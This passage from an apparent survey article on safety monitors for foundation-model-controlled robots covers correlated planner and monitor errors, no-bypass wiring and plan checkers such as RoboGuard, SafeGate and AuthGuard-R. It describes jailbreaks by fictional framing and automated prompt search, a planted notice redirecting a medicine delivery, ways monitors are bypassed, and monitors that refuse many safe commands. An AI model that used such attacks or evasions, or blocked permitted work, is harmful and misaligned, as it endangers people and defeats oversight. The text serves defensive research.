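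Two components can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose that 1% of hazards are hard to detect, such as a person in dark clothes in a dark aisle. The planner and the monitor each miss 10% of these and none of the others, so each has an overall miss rate of 0.001, as before. Even if their misses among these hard cases are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or one in 10,000, which is about as bad as the 10% case in the table. An engineer who checks only for shared hardware, software and data would not find this problem.

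### The argument for an external monitor

Kim and colleagues argue that a robot run by foundation models needs a separate monitor that nothing can bypass. (Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, including language models and VLAs.) Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Foundation models make errors in open settings, where nobody can list every task and hazard in advance.
2. A model cannot put a reliable bound on its own errors.
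3. An external check can.

One reason to expect errors in open settings is that real-world datasets contain very few catastrophic failures, so a model has the fewest examples of the cases that matter most. People who think safety belongs in the model's training can reply that the error rate isn't fixed. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method called SafeVLA, which uses constrained reinforcement learning to train a policy for safety as well as task success. The paper's own method trains a policy on corrections that a "safety teacher" has already made.

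I think the best argument for this view is that a well-trained planner can avoid trouble long before a monitor would stop the robot, for example by choosing another aisle when a shift ends and people start walking out.

 

Better training reduces a monitor's workload but does not replace the monitor. Today's planners still make enough errors to need one, as the wrong destinations and dropped rules in earlier tests show. A policy that learns from a safety teacher also still needs something outside itself to supply the corrections. If training made planner errors rare enough, a monitor's false stops might do more harm than the errors it caught.

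Direct evidence shows that models are poor judges of their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judging model had written it.

A model's internal signals can reveal more than its stated judgement. A method called SAFE, on which *SAFECAST* (2026) builds, estimates the risk of failure from a policy's internal activations. It sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses recorded runs to keep a chosen error rate below a limit, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones. But *SAFECAST* describes how warnings can come late or not at all when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also uses a policy's internal features, can miss failures in which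 the policy is consistently wrong, such as when it confidently ignores an instruction. So a model can bound its errors in familiar conditions, but an open setting requires more than that. A learned external monitor has the same limitation, because its error rate also comes from tests under particular conditions.

The remaining claim is that an external check can do better. This is true for a rule such as "keep enough distance to stop", as long as the check's measurements and model of the robot are accurate. But such a check covers only hazards that someone has defined in advance. Recognising most other hazards requires a foundation model, so the first two premises also apply to the monitor. This is the most serious problem for the argument, and Kim and colleagues partly concede it. They write that models from different sources may share training data, design choices or evaluation methods,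 and they call for ways to measure the shared risk of failure.

In one example that combines both kinds of check, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A foundation model recognises the danger and widens the keep-out zone around the child from the usual 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and a fast physical filter enforces the zone. The filter can keep the distance reliably, but it would use the wrong distance if the model failed to recognise that the pan was hot. An external language model doesn't have to be error-free to help here, but its errors have to differ from the planner's.

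### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share far more mistakes than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

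A monitor's usefulness depends more on how often it errs at all when the model it checks is wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A second judge with independent errors would have caught over 90% of the first one's mistakes, but these judges caught only about 36%.

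Using a monitor from a different company doesn't ensure that its errors are independent of the planner's. Error correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Part of the correlation came from questions that were hard for all the models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty among the leading models, the average fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so a small model used as a monitor would make many more mistakes than the planner.

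A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving each of a robot's monitors a veto instead of a vote could make use of that variety, but the robot would then stop whenever any monitor objected wrongly.

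Some results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether AI agents had met specific requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The kind of task and the choice of measure may each explain some of the difference from Hossain and colleagues' result. The overlap between sets of errors is a smaller number than the chance that one judge errs when another has.

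Song also found that one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

Engineers may be able to choose a monitor by measuring how much it differs from the model it checks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could use the patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. Across 38 models, even the pairs that differed most on this measure agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning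 of the models' answers, used alone, barely predicted this excess agreement.

These tests make "we used a different company's model" a weak argument for a small β. But they all used questions, documents or computer tasks, so they don't give a value of β for a warehouse, where the planner and monitor may also share a camera.

### The no-bypass rule

The no-bypass rule requires every command to the motors to pass through the monitor, because the monitor can't stop a command that takes another route. Kim and colleagues would base the robot's safety on this boundary rather than on any single model being right.

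Engineers can enforce the rule in the wiring by connecting the planner's computer only to the monitor, and the monitor to the motor drives, so that the planner's commands can't bypass the monitor. Many industrial drives also have a safe-torque-off input, which lets the motor produce torque only while it receives a signal. A monitor that controls this signal can disable the motor even while another program is sending valid speed commands. A broken wire also disables the motor. Since removing torque doesn't actively brake the robot, a cart also needs brakes that engage when the signal disappears.

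In software, an interceptor program can receive the executor's commands and forward only the approved ones. This works only if the motor driver accepts commands only from the interceptor. In the first version of ROS, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, any program on the network can publish on any channel by default, so a forgotten joystick program could drive the motors directly. Engineers can prevent this by having the monitor sign each command with a key that no other program has. They can also run the planner in a virtual machine that has no access to the motors. Halos Core, an operating system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, can split a robot's computer into one virtual machine for AI software and another for safety-critical functions.

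What happens when the monitor gives no answer matters as much as the route commands take. In Agarwal's robot arm, the original command went through whenever the filter found no solution. A safer design blocks the command unless the monitor approves it. If the warehouse robot's drives need a fresh approval every 50 milliseconds, the robot travels at most 10 cm after a monitor crash before it starts to brake.

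A planner that can edit the file that sets the size of the stop zone could also get around the monitor without sending a forbidden command. The rule therefore has to cover the monitor's settings, its software updates and any maintenance port. One useful test is to switch the monitor off and try to move the robot by every route the testers can think of.

### Three designs

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a stopping agent to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The agent's only rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. It runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language from the navigation software. When the agent signals a stop, an interceptor replaces the navigation commands with zero speed. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, verified the agent's decision logic, and a second tool proved that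 a model of the interceptor gives the stop priority. In laboratory tests, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within 5 cm.

The prototype is independent mainly in its software design. The agent and the navigation software run on the same computer and read the same laser scan, which another program produces by flattening 3D sensor data into two dimensions. If that program omits an overhanging shelf, neither can detect it. The interceptor also forwards commands unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashed, the robot would keep driving. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the shared hardware and say that a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors.

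The formal proof shows only that once the agent has registered an obstacle as too close, it will eventually register that it has stopped. It sets no limit on how long this takes. Even with no delay, a robot with the warehouse robot's brakes could stop within the 5 cm threshold only from speeds below about 0.45 m/s.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on hardware. Its monitor detects people in camera images and stops the robot when someone enters a danger zone. The monitor runs in parallel on two identical, inexpensive boards, each with its own memory and power supply. The boards exchange regular "still running" messages and check each other's voltage. A language model helped turn a safety standard into a distance formula during design but plays no part while the robot runs.

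Over 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the monitor took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to go from image to decision, and 58 at worst. The warehouse robot can travel about 12 cm in that worst case. When the researchers injected faults, the system detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38. After a serious fault, a board needed about 40 seconds to restart, during which the other board kept working but was the robot's only protection.

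Two identical boards offer good protection against a random hardware fault but almost none against a mistake in the vision model. If the model misses a crouching worker on one board, it will probably miss the worker on the other, given a similar view. A wrong distance formula would also affect both boards. Huang and colleagues report how quickly the monitor reacts in the stopping task, but not how often it misses people. They present the design as a route towards performance level d, without claiming certification.

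NVIDIA's IGX Thor, an AI computer for robots, includes a separate safety processor with its own power, clock, and input and output connections. The safety processor should therefore keep running if the main processors crash or have a power fault. But they all sit on the same module, so water or a hard impact could destroy them together. In June 2026, eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* reported the launch of Halos for Robotics, a safety platform that includes IGX Thor.

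Halos can also use cameras mounted around the building, which neither of the other two designs attempts. These cameras can show a person behind a corner whom the robot's own sensors cannot detect. AI software turns the images into events such as "a worker has entered the loading area", and the safety processor decides what the robot should do. The safety processor has its own hardware but depends on the AI software for its information, so if the software misses the worker, the processor receives no event. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, but it might not be triggered when the software misses a worker in a clear, ordinary image.

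The cameras can also switch protection off. In NVIDIA's main example, an autonomous forklift moves very slowly while loading a trailer because its own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the safety processor mutes the forklift's onboard safety system until a worker enters or the camera images degrade.

Muting the onboard sensors raises the chance that a person goes undetected. Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 times, independently. Together they miss a person once in a million times, but when the onboard sensors are muted, the rate rises to one in 1,000 because only the cameras are left. TÜV Rheinland, an outside certification company, has inspected the safety concept for this example. NVIDIA says that the combined system is more reliable than onboard sensors alone but gives no failure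 rates.

The Halos programme also shows how hard it is to separate the teams. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether robot makers have integrated NVIDIA's safety components correctly. Agility, for example, is using the lab for its humanoid Digit. The maker then takes the lab's certificate to an outside certifier for final approval. NVIDIA says this saves time because nobody has to assess the platform from scratch for each new robot. But an error missed in the original assessment could end up in every robot built on the platform.

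## Checking a plan's meaning and its permission

A collision filter checks distances and speeds, so it won't stop a robot from gently placing a soft toy on a hot stove or carrying medicine down an empty corridor to the wrong ward. Catching these errors requires knowing what the objects are and what somebody asked for. Filters that look for harmful text don't solve this either. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that "move forward" is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff.

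To catch such errors, a monitor has to check the plan, preferably before the robot sets off.

### One rule and a five-step plan

Many of these monitors express their rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls it the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do. Its basic statements, called atomic propositions, are either true or false at a given moment. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives "The robot is in the lab" as an example. The operators G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until) specify when these statements must be true.

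Take the rule "never be near a person while carrying something hot". Let *hot* mean that the robot is holding something hot, and *near* that a person is within 1 metre. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rule becomes

G ¬(*hot* ∧ *near*).

Suppose a robot in a care home plans to serve soup. The monitor predicts the situation after each step and fills in the two propositions.

| Step | *hot* | *near* | *hot* ∧ *near* |
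|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the stove | false | false | false |
| 2. Pick up the pot of soup | true | false | false |
| 3. Carry it to the table where a resident is sitting | true | true | **true** |
| 4. Put the pot on the table | false | true | false |
| 5. Return to the charger | false | false | false |

The plan fails at step 3, and the harmless steps after it don't change that because G applies to every row. The planner could fix the plan by leaving the pot on a counter 2 metres from the resident.

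Step 4 passes, although it leaves a pot of hot soup in front of the resident. The rule covers only carrying, so hot things left within reach would need another rule. The table also shows only the end of each step. If the resident were standing in the hallway instead, the robot could brush past them with the pot during step 3 and every row would still pass. A careful monitor also has to check the propositions during each step.

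A program can do this check by turning the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states and arrows. The soup rule needs only two states, "fine so far" and "broken", and the automaton can never leave "broken". Other rules need more memory, such as "close the fridge if you have opened it". An open fridge doesn't violate that rule yet, but a plan that ends with the fridge open fails.

Once the automaton exists, checking a finished plan takes about one lookup per step, but finding a plan that satisfies the rules can be much harder. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that common forms of this reasoning are PSPACE-complete, which in practice means the work can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. Standard temporal logic also requires each condition to be either true or false, so if the robot is 95% sure that the pot is cold, an engineer has to decide whether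 the pot counts as *hot*.

### Rules that experts check

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues at Brown University put an automaton of this kind between a language-model planner and a robot. A designer wrote the rules in English, GPT-4 translated them into temporal logic, and experts checked the formulas, which is easier than writing them from scratch. While the robot works, the software "chip" blocks any action that would break a rule. A language model then explains the violation to the planner, which proposes something else.

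The team compared this with simply telling GPT-4 the rules. They used simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, while the other also covered objects.

| How the rules were applied | No rule broken: rooms / objects | Task completed: rooms / objects |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38% / 30% | 90% / 94% |
| In the planner's prompt | 56% / 56% | 100% / 100% |
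| In the prompt, with wording by experts | 54% / 62% | 100% / 96% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% / 94% | 76% / 88% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |

The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a run counted as unsafe only if it entered a state that the automaton forbids, and the chip exists to block those states. The simulator also gave the chip the position of everything. The rows above it are more informative. Planners that had the rules in their prompt still broke at least one rule in about 40% of runs. Translation errors made 6 to 16% of the unchecked runs unsafe and also lowered task completion.

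The team tested up to ten rules on a real Spot, a four-legged robot. The planner with the rules in its prompt followed them in 75% of runs when there were fewer than five, and in none when there were more than five. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably follow ten rules much better. In three other tests, the rules contradicted the task. The planners without the chip attempted the task and broke the rules, while the chip aborted it.

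### RoboGuard writes rules for the scene

Expert-checked rules work best when the designer knows the building. A robot that enters unfamiliar rooms needs a way to get from "do not harm anyone" to the particular places and objects it must avoid. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a second language model for this. Their system, RoboGuard, works as follows:

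1. Before deployment, a designer describes the robot's commands and writes general rules in English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a list of regions and objects and the connections between them.
3. The second model reads the rules and the map, but never the user's instruction. It reasons through each rule and writes formulas for this particular scene. If a person is standing in region 21, for example, it might write G ¬goto(region 21).
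4. An ordinary program joins the formulas with "and", builds an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it.
5. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the final stage as control synthesis, which is supposed to follow the original plan as closely as the rules allow. For example, if a plan visits regions 3, 21 and 7 but the safety formulas rule out region 21, the nearest permitted plan might visit only 3 and 7. However, their algorithm as published only accepts or rejects plans. When it rejects one, it returns the safety formulas without a repaired route.

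The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against people who want the robot to do harm. They used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone, and tried ten phrasings of each in three simulated environments. The attacker either asked outright, presented the request as part of a fictional story, or used another language model to search for wording that the planner would accept. The table gives the share of attempts that led to an unsafe plan.

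| Attack | Planner alone | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated search, run on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated search on the guarded robot, seeing only RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same search with access to RoboGuard's formulas and map | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the automated search succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on.

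The planner and the rule writer were both GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't explain the improvement. The attacks worked by giving the planner persuasive text that the rule writer never received.

The program enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the failures came from missing or wrong formulas. In some tests, the rule writer had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, the attacker's success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% without step-by-step reasoning, and to 25.7% when the model's output was also more random.

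RoboGuard's rules depend just as much on the map. When a prompt told the robot to find and hit a person, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule to apply and let the robot explore. Once the person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away. If the object detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have written that rule.

### Task safety contracts

RoboGuard did much worse in a test that another team designed. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, gave it 100 unsafe household and service commands, and it accepted 39. The earlier test used seven kinds of deliberate harm that RoboGuard's general rules covered fairly well. The new commands included hazards that arise from missing information, such as a request to bring someone a bottle without saying what is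 in it. A check for forbidden actions misses this kind of hazard because the requested action isn't itself forbidden.

In SafeGate, the system built by Obi and colleagues, a language model first looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, and lists what it doesn't know. The next stage matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, based on a safety standard for personal care robots. A fixed program then authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. If a hazard matches no template, the program holds the command until somebody writes one.

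An authorised command gets a task safety contract, which has three parts. For the soup robot, it might contain:

- **a guard**, which must be true before a particular action: the lid is on before the robot lifts the pot;
- **an invariant**, which must be true throughout: nobody is within 1 metre while the robot holds the pot;
- **an abort condition**, which stops the task if it ever becomes true: the pot tilts by more than 20 degrees.

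The planner receives the contract as input when it writes the plan. A verifier then simulates the plan step by step and checks the three kinds of condition. If the planner can't repair a failing plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command after all.

The contract stays in force while the robot moves. The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation causes a halt, after which the monitor rejects every action, so the planner can't undo the halt by proposing something that looks harmless. A working robot would need a condition for releasing this latched stop, but the paper gives none.

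A monitor that checks only before and after an action can miss a hazard that appears during it. If carrying the pot takes ten seconds and a resident walks up after two, the monitor may not detect the resident until the robot arrives. The contract therefore can't replace a fast filter on the robot's motion.

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The table compares it with RoboGuard, with SELP (an earlier planner that also uses temporal logic) and with two language models that judged each command directly.

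| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (using GPT-4o) | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP (using GPT-4o) | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard (using GPT-4o) | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o alone missed no hazards in this test either, but it held up almost half of the safe commands. SafeGate's structure therefore mostly reduced needless refusals. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It asked about only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone.

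A result of zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the team that built SafeGate also built the benchmark. In another 30 simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked everything and RoboGuard let 28 through, but a system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly. All these figures concern the decision before the robot starts. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the contracts and the halt, from tests on a real robot.

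### A language model as safety planner and judge

SafeGate and RoboGuard leave the final decision to a fixed program. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, a system for teams of robots that relies more on language models. One model drafts the plan. A second checks it for problems such as two robots using the same space or a grasp with no matching release, and the first model revises the draft. Each robot also has a model that predicts whether the robot can carry out its next action. A judge model scores the finished plan against 15 risk criteria, but the score doesn't block the plan. Control barrier functions (the filters described earlier) limit the robots' motion.

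Khan and colleagues tested SAFER on 40 tasks in five scenes. With GPT-4o, the judge found an average of 16.8 to 20.4 violations per task, depending on the scene. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-r1, it found 5.8 to 12.8. All of these averages were lower than those for GPT-4o without SAFER, but it's hard to tell how much of the DeepSeek-r1 improvement comes from SAFER because the model changed too. Since the judge was itself a language model, the figures don't measure how many of the violations would have hurt anyone, or how many the judge missed.

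SAFER also needs more model calls than RoboGuard. For a 12-step plan with one round of review, the safety model, the revision, the judge and 12 checks by the robots' own models add up to 15 extra calls. RoboGuard adds one call of about 4,330 tokens per check, and the automaton does the rest of the check. If every call took 2 seconds, SAFER would add 30 seconds over the whole task and RoboGuard 2 seconds per check. Ravichandran and colleagues measured overhead in tokens and calls, so the real delay could differ a lot. Khan and colleagues evaluated SAFER on only 40 tasks because of the expense of commercial models.

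SAFER's safety model can comment on any problem it detects, while RoboGuard can enforce only rules that can be written as a formula about the robot's commands, and SafeGate only rules that fit a template. A free-form reviewer like SAFER's is therefore useful for improving a plan, but its comments can't guarantee that the planner will fix the problem.

### Safe and authorised

A plan can pass every check described so far and still be one that nobody asked for. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that has to take a package of medicine from a pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats this as an update and plots a new route. The route has no obstacles and the robot keeps to the speed limit, so a physical safety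 check approves it.

The notice has no authority to change where the medicine goes, whether it is malicious, out of date or true. An action is safe if it causes no physical hazard, and authorised if it stays within what an entitled person approved. Following the notice could therefore be safe but unauthorised. An action can also be authorised but unsafe, such as continuing an approved delivery to Station 101 when a patient has fallen in the corridor.

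AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects and places, along with limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally, so any later change invalidates the signature. The software also records where each piece of information came from. The planner may use text from a camera to determine that a corridor is closed, but not to change the destination.

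Each proposed action must then pass two separate checks, one for authorisation and one for safety. A trip to Station 103 fails the authorisation check because the signed destination is Station 101. If Station 101 really is closed, the robot can ask for a change, and the operator can sign a new mission. A monitor that rejected all changes would be easy to build, but it would block this legitimate one.

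Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were unauthorised but physically safe, so the safety gate alone accepted all of them, as intended. With both gates in place, the system rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials in which they planted text meant to change a language-model planner's mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions.

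That score mostly shows that the comparison works as programmed. The gate only checks whether 103 equals 101, not whether the planted text is convincing. The trials also stopped at symbolic actions and didn't use a robot or a full simulator.

During development, one mission mistakenly allowed the robot to return to base without first requiring a trusted low-battery reading, so the gate let an unjustified return through. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Location errors could cause similar problems. If the robot's estimated location is Room 101 but it is actually in Room 103, the gate will approve a delivery to the wrong room.

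### When only the sequence is wrong

A plan can be unacceptable even when each action in it is acceptable on its own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. A planning agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft and then plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight. It later amends the cargo list, where the cargo field looks ordinary but the free text mentions ammunition. When the aircraft crosses the front line, it is misusing the marking.

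To catch this, a monitor has to track where the aircraft is, keep a record that it still holds the marking, and interpret the text. Kekatos and colleagues built a separate check for each task, one spatial, one temporal and one semantic. They tested the checks on nine attacks in simulation, using software agents rather than robots. Each check alone let seven attacks through, and the best pair let three through. All three together stopped every attack, provided that the monitor also refused actions it flagged as only possible rule violations. When it referred these actions to a person instead, one attack counted as successful.

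The combined monitor caught every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence in two settings, with 400 randomised scenarios in each, but these scenarios were variations on attacks the team had designed. The checks took about 5 microseconds per event. The semantic check was only a list of keywords, so an attacker could evade it by choosing other words. A language model in its place would be harder to fool but much slower.

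Enforcing the rules also caused some missions to fail. A scripted planner that didn't know the rules completed all of its 400 missions, but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the monitor, it broke none and completed 85%. In the missions it gave up, it could not reach any permitted facility.

The most useful lesson for robots comes from two gaps the team found in their own system. Three software tools could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could issue itself the permission a rule required and proceed. The team closed these gaps by testing every tool that could have the forbidden effect and by recording who issued each permission. A robot's monitor needs the same fixes. For example, a rule against placing a toy on a hot stove must also cover dropping or pushing it there.

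### Does the critic share the planner's weaknesses?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a language model that reviews a plan may overlook what the planner overlooked. One remedy is to have the model write rules and a simple program enforce them. RoboGuard shows how much this can achieve even when the same model, GPT-4o, both plans and writes the rules. Keeping the user's text away from the rule writer protected it from persuasion, but doesn't fix gaps in knowledge that it shares with the planner. If GPT-4o doesn't treat a hammer as a weapon when it plans, it may also fail to do so when it writes the rules.

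Another advantage of rules over a critic's opinion is that someone who knows the notation can read a rule such as G ¬goto(region 21) before the robot moves. The program then applies the rule the same way at every step, whatever arguments the planner produces. With the safety chip, expert review of the rules removed the remaining violations.

RoboGuard gives up most of this benefit because it writes new rules while the robot is working, when nobody has time to review them. The safety chip uses reviewed rules, but they don't adapt to a new scene. SafeGate's templates look like the best compromise so far. People write and check them in advance, and the language model only has to pick the ones that apply and fill in the object names. The model can still miss a hazard, but if it detects one that has no template, the robot waits.

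As with the hot pan and the child, all these designs depend on other software to recognise what is in the scene. If the camera software mistakes the pot of soup for a vase, *hot* stays false and the soup rule doesn't stop the robot.

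## Watching a learned policy while it acts

An approved plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. Suppose a monitor has approved a plan to put a pot of soup on an empty counter, and a VLA moves the arm. The gripper may close on the lid instead of the handle, or the arm may freeze with the pot in the air. Neither event appears in the plan, so a monitor must watch the policy run to detect either one.

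### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can score how unfamiliar the policy's input is by comparing the camera images and joint positions with those recorded during successful runs. A large difference raises the score. But a new tablecloth also raises it, even if the robot can cope with the change.

A monitor can also check whether the policy's predictions agree with each other. Many VLAs predict a batch of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive batches overlap. If the policy first predicts that the gripper will pass to the left of the pot and half a second later predicts that it will pass to the right, something is probably wrong. In 2024, Agia and colleagues turned this check into a measure called STAC, as part of a monitor named Sentinel. The check would miss a policy that heads steadily for the wrong pot.

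A third source is the policy's internal signals, the thousands of numbers it computes between receiving an image and choosing an action. A small network called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers are associated with failure.

Lack of progress is another warning sign, and it can reveal a robot that is stuck but still acting consistently. Sentinel used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to check whether the task was progressing. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe on the VLA's internal signals to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the usual schedule and raises an alarm once the robot's lag passes a threshold. For example, if a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10, so an estimate of 80% means the robot is 30 percentage points behind.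 The probe ran 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that use a separate foundation model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared earlier detectors on 600 simulated runs of the VLA π0.5, half of which failed. The table gives each detector's ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would get 50%. For the last column, they trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on three others.

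| What the detector uses | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera images | 88.1% | 66.7% |
| Uncertainty in the predicted actions | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Disagreement between successive predictions (STAC) | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| Unfamiliar internal signals | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| Internal signals, with failed runs in the training data (SAFE) | 93.0% | 89.6% |

The unfamiliarity detectors lost most of their advantage on unseen tasks, presumably because a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not it is going well. SAFE's performance dropped much less, but it learned from 300 failed runs that the other detectors did not have.

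STAC did no better than chance here, but it has worked elsewhere. In *SAFE*, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), it scored 85% on unseen tasks with one VLA and 48% with another. Engineers therefore have to test a detector on the policy it will monitor.

### How two detectors work

At each step, SAFE's small network reads the last layer of the VLA and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The simpler of its two versions adds these numbers up, so the score climbs while the run looks bad. To train the detector, someone only has to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

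In one of the simulated benchmarks Gu and colleagues used, successful runs ended as soon as the task was done, while failed runs continued to the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds would have told them apart perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared the detectors' scores at the same point in every run of a task.

Gu and colleagues tested the detector on a real Franka arm doing 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. The ROC-AUC was 86.8% on tasks the detector had trained on and 64.2% on tasks it hadn't, compared with an average of 78% on unseen tasks in simulation. They suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had no common pattern.

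Detection time also varied. On one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 15% of successful runs. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector must have been responding to the scene and the instruction. In the examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

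*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which needs no failed runs for training. Its most reliable version trains a network to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be longer when the observation is unfamiliar.

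The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on policies trained for one task each, not on VLAs. The tasks included fitting a square nut onto a peg in simulation and using a real two-armed robot to fold a towel and clean up a spill. To make the runs harder, they raised the simulated camera by 10 cm partway through, pulled the real towel away from the robot, or started with it crumpled.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left uninterrupted, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A score of 76% could mean catching 80% of failures while stopping 28% of successful runs. These averages use the best of several scoring methods in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one method in advance would probably do worse.

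FAIL-Detect's main score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which sampled 256 predictions each time. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera images.

### Setting the alarm threshold

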